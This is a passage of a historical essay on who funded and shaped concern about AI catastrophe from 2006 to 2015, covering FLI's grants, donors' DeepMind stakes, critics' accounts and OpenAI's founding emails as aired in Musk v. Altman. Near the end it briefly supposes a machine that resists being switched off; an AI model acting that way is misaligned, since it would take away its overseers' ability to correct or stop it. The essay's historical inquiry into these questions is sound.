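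The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held an open competition for the first $6 million. About 300 teams applied, asking for about $100 million in all (FLI, *AI grant results*, 2015). On 1 July, Tegmark announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million over three years (*And the winners are…*, 2015). The extra money came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that relied on the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

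Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000 because its staff thought that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Its contribution also made it easier to fund short projects. FLI had to spend exactly $2 million of Musk's money in each of three years, so a one-year project would have used up part of the first year's money and left money unallocated in the second and third.

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Main source of the donor's wealth |
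|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–07 | Thiel | Singularity Institute | $300,000 in matching funds | PayPal |
| Lifetime total, undated | Tallinn | MIRI | $1,631,447, including matching funds | Skype |
| January 2015 | Musk | FLI | $10 million promised | PayPal, Tesla and SpaceX |
| July 2015 | Open Philanthropy | FLI's grant competition | $1,186,000 | Facebook |

Tegmark told a reporter that all earlier investment had gone into making machines more intelligent and that "this is the first time there's been an investment in the other" (Malay Mail (2015)). Thiel, however, had been paying for work on the risk since 2006. Open Philanthropy's narrower claim, that this was the first formal call for research proposals in the field, is more plausible. The call was new in that mainstream university researchers could apply for money to work on AI safety.

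The grants benefited some of the people who had helped to raise the concern and write the research agenda. The largest, £1 million, went to a joint centre run by FHI and CSER, and three other Oxford projects also won funding, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Dewey, who worked at FHI, had co-written the research priorities on which the competition was based, and he helped FLI run it. Russell, another main author of the priorities, led a winning project. A panel of reviewers made the decisions, and nothing suggests that either man judged his own application.

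The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) names two former sceptics among the recipients, Dietterich and Veloso, who were both members of the 2009 AAAI panel. Veloso's project was about AI systems that explain their decisions to people, work the panel had also recommended, so she could take the money without changing her mind about superintelligence. Dietterich had welcomed Musk's gift months before FLI announced that he would receive some of it.

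Musk's money may have encouraged some researchers to describe their existing work as safety research. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reported its staff's growing concern about proposals that were nominally about AI safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. Staff also thought eight grants had gone to people or groups in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its money) who would probably have pursued similar projects without them. In those cases the grants did little to change what people studied, but they increased the number of researchers who appeared to be working on AI risk.

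The grants were too small to have bought many opinions, and a researcher who simply wanted money would have done better to look for a job at DeepMind. The average grant was about $190,000, and many projects received around $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy's staff thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. Together the 37 projects received about $2.3 million a year. DeepMind spent £44.3 million on payroll and related costs in 2015 (Pulse), nearly thirty times as much at that year's exchange rate.

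In 2015, Dario Amodei joined the competition's review panel as an adviser to Open Philanthropy and argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round. Ten did, and four of those received grants. His participation is evidence that he was interested in safety years before he had a commercial interest in Anthropic's products.

### Stakes in AI companies

Thiel, Tallinn and Musk had made their fortunes from online payments or telephone calls, which gave them no particular reason to exaggerate the danger of AI. But all three also invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in January 2014, and owning shares in an AI company might have given them such a reason.

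Thiel contributed £1.4 million of the first £2 million that DeepMind raised, according to the article *DeepMind and Google*. The article puts DeepMind's sale price at $600 million (other reports ranged from $400 million to $650 million) and the return to early investors at 5,000 per cent. On £1.4 million, that would be a profit of about £70 million, roughly seventy times the Thiel Foundation's reported gifts to MIRI.

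It is hard to see Thiel's donations as advertising for his DeepMind shares, because he began giving to the Singularity Institute in 2006, four years before DeepMind was founded. But the donations are also poor evidence that he was afraid of AI. Thiel, one of the institute's main donors, wanted powerful AI sooner. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, one of the institute's conferences, he said that his biggest fear was not a robot uprising but that the singularity would take too long to come, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline.

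Tallinn's stake was much smaller. A commenter who is evidently Tallinn corrected the web post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, explaining that his fund had joined only the second and third investment rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. At the reported sale prices, that stake was worth between $4 million and $6.5 million. This exceeds the lifetime total MIRI lists for his donations, so he may have made more from DeepMind than he gave to MIRI, the best-known organisation warning about AI.

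According to Pulse, Musk owned 505,051 DeepMind shares through a trust, and Hinton owned 13,126. Alexander counts Hinton among the independent experts. That fairly describes his position today, but he was once a small shareholder in DeepMind and an employee of another AI company.

Google bought DeepMind a year before the San Juan conference, so by then the three donors had no shares in it left to promote. Musk had invested in DeepMind first and gave his $10 million after the sale, the reverse of Thiel's order. Musk still ran Tesla, which was developing software to help drive its cars, and public fear of AI would not have been good for that business.

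Investors may have had reasons other than profit. Someone who expects a company to build a dangerous machine might buy shares to monitor or influence the company, and the terms of DeepMind's sale are some evidence of this. Google promised to set up an ethics board, and Tallinn said the offer was a strong motive for accepting the deal, according to the Oxford Martin School's article. It is hard to explain why anyone would bargain for such a board if the danger was only a sales pitch.

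But the promise required little of Google. The article contrasts DeepMind with companies such as Lucid.AI, whose ethics boards had a public presence. DeepMind's spokesperson answered that it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI, and that they would need a lot of time to learn about the field. This may have been true, but the board's members and decisions were not public, so nobody outside could check whether it restrained the company. The demand for a board is therefore better evidence that DeepMind's sellers were concerned than that Google was.

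Founders Fund, Thiel's venture-capital firm, linked several of these groups. Nosek, one of its founders, represented it on DeepMind's board, although DeepMind's founders always kept a majority. He and the fund's chief scientist appear in the San Juan booklet, and Scott Phoenix of Vicarious had been an entrepreneur in residence at the fund. Investors, AI developers and people who worried about AI knew one another before the conference, at least in this part of Silicon Valley.

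Open Philanthropy is harder to classify. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, which had its own AI laboratory by 2015, so some of the grant money came from a company with a large interest in AI. But the head of that laboratory was LeCun, who thinks the danger is overblown, which suggests that Facebook was not using its co-founder's philanthropy to spread fear of AI.

In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, then a non-profit, with pledges of $1 billion from backers who included Thiel. Sutskever, who had been in San Juan as a Google researcher, became its research director. The founders presented the laboratory as a way to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. From then on, concern about the danger could help an AI developer attract donors and staff. But Musk had donated to FLI eleven months earlier, and the people who argued in print that the danger was real had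 started long before that.

### What AI researchers stood to lose from public alarm

AI researchers had a professional interest in keeping the public calm. Horvitz was unusually frank about this in his 2014 memo for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford programme that produces a report on AI and society every few years. He proposed the study early in 2014, the university accepted it that June, and he and his wife paid for it. In the memo, he asked how anxiety about losing control of machines might lead to a "slow down or shutdown of important AI research", and noted in passing that some people consider the anxiety premature or mistaken.

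Loss of control is one of 18 topics in the memo. Horvitz treats it as a real question, asking how a dangerous superintelligence might come about and what people could do in advance to make it less likely. But he also writes that anxieties need attention "even if they are unwarranted", and that studies could reduce them by showing the feared outcomes are infeasible. He doesn't mention that a study might instead find the danger greater than expected and give people good reason to be more anxious.

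Horvitz had concerns beyond money and status. He thought that slow adoption of AI in medicine was already causing unnecessary deaths, and expected such delays to go on doing more harm than the problems that worried other people. If he was right, a public panic that held back AI would have killed patients. A person can sincerely believe this while working for a company that would profit from faster adoption. Since his belief and his salary both gave him reason to favor faster adoption, an outsider cannot tell how much each influenced his position.

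Several members of the AAAI panel also worked on the Stanford study. Grosz chaired the committee that oversaw it, Horvitz, Mitchell and Alan Mackworth sat on that committee, and Peter Stone led the group that wrote the first report. They were all well qualified, but the overlap meant that a handful of people from the sceptical 2009 panel also oversaw the most durable academic study of the same questions.

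Biologists had learned from genetically modified food that public opposition could harm a field. Paul Berg cited that example in 2009 when he advised AI researchers to speak to the public early. A researcher who takes the comparison seriously will see public alarm as a threat to the field, whether or not the alarm is justified.

It is hard to say how strongly this affected the panel in 2009. Nobody with any power was proposing to stop AI research, so the threat to members' careers was remote. People who have spent thirty years on a technology do not easily conclude that it could be a catastrophe, and the members' shared enthusiasm for AI, which had led most of them into the field, may have influenced them more than any calculation about funding.

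By the same reasoning, a warning from someone inside the field deserves some extra weight, because that person had something to lose. Russell is the clearest example. In August 2013, well over a year before Musk's gift, he chaired a panel at the main international AI conference on what would happen if the field succeeded. The speakers included Sandberg of FHI, Thrun and Bryson, who remembered the 45-minute discussion as intense but cordial. Russell later received substantial funding for safety work, including $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for a new centre at Berkeley (*More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*), but he had taken up the subject before that money was available.

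### What risk organisations and companies stood to gain

The staff of the risk organisations had the most direct interest in alarm about AI. A MIRI researcher who decided that superintelligence was harmless would have had to find another job, while an AI professor who decided the same could have carried on as before. FHI expected its share of the 2015 grant to make it the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI. This interest affects the survey Bostrom ran and the conference FLI organised, because people who depended on concern about AI chose whom to invite to both.

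Money is a less convincing explanation of why the participants became concerned. When Omohundro and Yudkowsky wrote their first papers on the subject, the work paid little, and a programmer in California who wanted to be rich had far better options than a small non-profit. Money more likely determined which of the concerned people could work on the problem full time and which of their ideas reached an audience.

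Open Philanthropy's staff saw some risk that research on AI safety would draw attention to the field and lead to "counterproductive regulation", a concern that does not fit well with the theory of regulatory capture. They made the grant because they expected such work, on balance, to make bad regulation less likely. Like Horvitz, they worried that governments would overreact, although they took the danger from AI much more seriously than he did.

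AI companies could in principle have gained from alarm in 2015, because the idea that AI might end the world made it sound powerful, which could attract investors. Google also had the lawyers to cope with regulations that would have ruined a start-up. But DeepMind's founders did not act as if they were trying to exploit the fear. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, an essay for Edge, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) called safety and ethics an important topic but said that human-level AI was not just around the corner. They thought it would take a generation of talented researchers, and remarked that "doomsday images" were appearing in the media with some frequency.

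The essay contradicts the idea that DeepMind was using the prospect of imminent superintelligence to advertise itself in 2015. Its founders were publicly lowering expectations while they had the attention of every newspaper that had just covered the open letter. The essay does not establish what the three privately believed, since founders have obvious reasons to calm people down after selling their company to Google. Legg, at least, was interested in the subject before DeepMind existed, having written his doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines.

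## How later historians and critics explain the period

People now give two competing accounts of these years. In one, a small network of believers, funded by rich donors, built a field around an idea that few scientists took seriously. In the other, philosophers and computer scientists identified a real problem, and companies took it up later. Most people who give either account took part in the events or have since fallen out with people who did. Much of the newest evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

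### A network with donors behind it

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues give the most careful version of the first account in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They treat the people who worry about AI catastrophe as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They study four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. Their opening example is an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, takes a job building language models and reads the community's safety papers in the evenings. Members like this carry their ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

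Ahmed and colleagues date the community to the early 2000s but say it entered the mainstream in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to it. They therefore explain recent years better than 2008–15, though the mechanism they describe fits the earlier record quite well. By the summer of 2015, an outsider could have taken a survey of experts, a best-selling book, a research agenda and a grant competition for four separate signs of concern, although people from Bostrom's institute were involved in all of them.

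That is a good reason to count the four as fewer than four independent sources, but a weaker reason to think the concern is mistaken, because the first researchers on almost any new subject know one another and sit on one another's committees.

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the race to build AGI to a bundle of beliefs they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want people to use technology to outgrow the limits of the human body and mind, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres say that the bundle has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics and that the movement to build AGI uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

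Torres's explanation differs from the hype claim. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres accepts that Google and Microsoft want profits but calls the profit motive "only part of the picture", arguing that the AI companies exist partly because some people believed in the ideology. In *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s and its great influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015. If those dates are right, AI companies did not invent the worry, because the movement is nearly twenty years older than DeepMind.

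Torres has less support for the order of events in the Truthdig article, in which people begin to worry "as the AGI finish line got closer". Yudkowsky was working on the danger by 2005, when AGI did not seem close. He does fit Torres's pattern in another way, because he had at first wanted AI as soon as possible.

Gleiberman argues in *Effective Altruism* that the movement's leaders and funders set out to make transhumanism respectable, and that replacing its optimism with a focus on safety and existential risk was a key part of their strategy. The dates also fit her account poorly. Yudkowsky changed direction several years before effective altruism had a name, and Thiel, one of his main donors, was still complaining in 2009 that the singularity might take too long. Later funders may well have found safety a better way to promote transhumanism, but Yudkowsky seems more likely to have changed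 his mind.

Torres, a former insider who is now one of the field's fiercest critics, wrote a short history of it, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, with SJ Beard of the Cambridge risk centre. That background gives Torres knowledge that outsiders lack, but may also have left personal grievances. Asterisk's reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, suggests that Torres might really be objecting to analytic moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant thought experiments unrelated to AI. That may be right about the ethics, but it doesn't address the history of who knew whom and who provided the money.

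Both papers appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the editors believe a small group of industrialists constrains what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. The editors were therefore likely to welcome papers about the influence of money.

Two books of 2025 brought the criticism to a wider public. In "Machines of Loving Grace", a chapter of *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker recalls Kurzweil's claim in 2009 that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty. That does not seem to have happened. Becker's criticism of the optimists is fair, but the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom never depended on Kurzweil's dates. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* is mainly about OpenAI, so most of its story starts at the end of this period.

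### A concern that companies took up later

Huw Price, a philosopher who was academic director of CSER, the Cambridge centre that Tallinn helped to found, has answered the critics most directly. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) replied to the claim, made in a *Nature* editorial, that fear of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms. He argues from principle rather than history, saying that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

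Price uses the accident rate of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, that rate is roughly one in ten million flights. The most-cited AI authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey put that risk at 8 per cent on average, which is 800,000 times as high. The gap is so large that the differences between a flight and a one-off invention hardly matter.

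On this principle, the motives of people who give a warning should matter little. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold on its seals. He writes that good procedures filter out attacks on the character of people who raise an alarm, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of their advice. The critics think that theirs do. Nobody has accident records for superintelligence, so the probabilities must come from experts, and Ahmed and colleagues ask how a community of experts forms its beliefs. Price therefore needs the history, at least to show that his experts reached their views by thinking about the problem.

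Price names Russell as one of the leading voices, which helps his case because Russell had a distinguished career in AI before he turned to the risk. But Price is describing opinion in 2023, so for the earlier years his essay is better evidence of how a participant defends the concern than of how the concern began.

Journalists who took no part supply some of the missing history, though they depend on the participants' memories. *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, recounts how his institute got its first money. According to the profile, Bostrom talked to James Martin about existential risk and transhumanism, and Martin was "blown away". In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute. The description of Martin's reaction may be embellished, because institutes tend to improve their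 founding stories and the source was a long-time member of this one. The gift is easier to check, and it supports both accounts of the period. Martin's money allowed a university to employ philosophers to study such risks before the AAAI panel met.

The early concern was only partly academic. Bostrom, Chalmers and Russell held university posts, but Yudkowsky did not. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, shedding academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

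According to a summary of *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (2025), by the journalist and Altman biographer Keach Hagey, Yudkowsky influenced Thiel's early investments in AI, inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel. Thiel later discussed DeepMind's progress with Altman. If Hagey is right, ideas about superintelligence helped create the companies, which is nearly the reverse of the hype claim. Her account also fits what Gebru and Torres would expect, since the ideas passed through a handful of people who knew one another and had money.

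### What OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015

Emails from 2015 are better evidence of motive than later recollections, because nobody writing then knew how events would turn out. The lawsuit and OpenAI's blog made many of them public, and a reader collected them in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the first exchange in the same words and identifies the court case it came from.

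On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would receive start-up-like pay. He said they would "aggressively support all regulation".

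This email presents the laboratory as a response to worry about AI. That reasoning is convenient, though, because it gives anyone who believes that AI is both dangerous and unstoppable an excuse to build it, and every competitor can use the same excuse.

A month later Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and suggested five people to govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Where it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, "the 5 of us would decide". Moskovitz's fortune would soon help pay for FLI's safety grants, although nothing in the email suggests he had agreed to the role. Critics of the network can cite the email as a strong example of what concerns them. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter on such giving, describes a tension between advancing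 powerful AI through leading laboratories and trying to make it safe, and Altman's plan had that tension from the start.

In the same email, Altman mentioned a "regulation letter". He wanted to wait until the laboratory was under way, then release the letter with a message saying that the new work had made him think about what constraints the world needs. He was happy to leave Musk's name off. "Agree on all," Musk replied. This exchange is the closest the 2015 emails come to the story of regulatory capture, since a future AI developer was planning when and how to call for rules. The planned message was also slightly staged, because Altman had the letter in mind before the work began. But neither man said in the exchange what the rules would be or whom they would hurt, and they had no company to protect yet.

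Musk's private language matched his public warnings. In November he wrote to Altman that if he really thought AI might be the gravest near-term threat to human existence, he ought to act on it. Hayden Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* summarises the exhibit containing this remark. Altman needed little persuading, so Musk had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and the email is decent evidence that he was sincere.

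The drafts of OpenAI's announcement suggest that its founders did not plan to sell it through fear. In the opening paragraphs they exchanged in December, Musk and Altman promised AI that would benefit humanity, free of any duty to make money, and did not mention extinction. The finished announcement warned further down that AI could damage society if people built or used it badly. Musk had asked for a name that "doesn't sound too ominous". He wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent, and Greg Brockman, another founder, thought that talk of "humanity winning" was the best way to become a leading research institution.

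OpenAI presented itself as benevolent, and its concern for humanity, though sincere, was already helping it hire. On the day of its announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his recruits "massive counteroffers". He suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and told Musk that the recruits were saying DeepMind lacked "do the right thing" on its side. Three weeks later Musk answered "Yup" when Sutskever wrote that OpenAI could share less of its science as AI came closer, but that sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

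### Musk's memory and the limits of the trial

Musk gave the jury a simpler explanation. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'," he said, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. The word means someone who unfairly favours their own species. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* gives a longer version, in which Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans and Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived. If Page did say this, the co-founder of the leading AI company of the day was doing the opposite of spreading alarm.

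Sources disagree on the date of the quarrel. Roytburg puts it in 2015, Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too* (2026) places it only late in the Obama years, and Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places it at a party in 2013. Musk was already calling AI the biggest existential threat in October 2014, so a quarrel in 2015 could have prompted him to start OpenAI but can't have been the source of his fear. He probably didn't invent the quarrel for the trial, since Tegmark described such an argument, including the charge of speciesism, in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. However, Tegmark is not a neutral source, as he is president of the institute that received Musk's $10 million.

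Musk gave an earlier explanation in an email of April 2016. A reporter had asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had called his fears "hysterical". Musk replied that no single company or person should control AI, and "That is why we created OpenAI." He didn't mention an insult. Mother Jones reports that in his 2025 deposition he said the person he had in mind was Hassabis of DeepMind. Part of his fear, then, was that one man would control a powerful AI. A permanent tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe, but one would also expect a rival to say this about the market leader.

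OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, questioned Musk's motives rather than the danger of AI. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge. Musk claimed to have met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and Savitt asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said the meeting was about AI safety. Musk also told lawyers that he had held off launching an AI company until 2023 because of the danger, as Jacobs reports in *Musk vs. OpenAI trial begins with internal emails, AGI governance, and billions*. But in 2015 he had drafted a text that called OpenAI a "non-profit artificial intelligence research company", so he may have meant that he held off launching a for-profit one.

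The advisory jury sided with OpenAI after three weeks, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The court was ruling on a dispute over OpenAI's turn towards profit and did not need to decide who was really afraid of AI in 2015. The judge had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026) reports. She also ruled that Musk's expert witness could not discuss extinction, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

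That expert was Russell, who was paid $5,000 an hour. Anyone who now cites him as a disinterested academic has to add that the owner of an AI company hired him to testify against a competitor. The fee is a reason to treat his 2026 evidence with caution, but it can't explain opinions he had long held. He told the court that the first company to build AGI would gain an increasing lead, and that the "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. Eleven years earlier, in San Juan, he had already complained of an industry arms race.

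Another weakness of the exhibits is that interested parties chose them. OpenAI selected the emails for its blog, and the two legal teams selected what to show the jury. Suppose the founders exchanged 1,000 emails in 2015, of which 40 mentioned the danger of AI and 400 mentioned beating Google. A lawyer could show the jury only one kind, and a juror couldn't tell which was typical. The documents are good evidence that Altman or Musk wrote a particular sentence on a particular day, but not of how much the idea mattered to him.

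### Where the accounts disagree

Several of the disagreements are smaller than the tone of the debate suggests.

| Question | A donor-funded network built the field | Companies took up a concern from outside | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did AI companies originate the worry? | No, a movement with roots in the early 1990s did | No, scientists and philosophers did, from the 1960s on | Emphasis |
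| Who paid to spread it? | A few rich technologists | The same people, with some help from universities | Emphasis |
| Did the worry come before the race to build AGI? | No, according to Torres | Yes | Fact, and the dates favour "yes" |
| Why did some transhumanists turn to safety? | To make their cause respectable, according to Gleiberman | Because they came to believe in the danger | Fact, but about private motives |
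| Would AI researchers have taken up the danger without the donors? | Probably not | Probably, once the technology improved | Fact, but about something that never happened |

The most important question is whether researchers would have become concerned without these donors, and the evidence on it is thin. Horvitz convened the AAAI panel without help from any of them, Russell chaired his session on the subject more than a year before Musk's gift, and Selman gave technical progress as the main reason for the change in opinion. This suggests that some researchers would have started to worry by 2015 anyway.

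But donors had paid Yudkowsky and Bostrom's colleagues to keep working on the arguments during the years when most of the field ignored them. Without that work, researchers impressed by deep learning would have had less reason to ask whether a machine might resist being switched off. They would probably have turned to privacy, weapons and unemployment, as most of the newly concerned researchers Khatchadourian met in 2015 did anyway.
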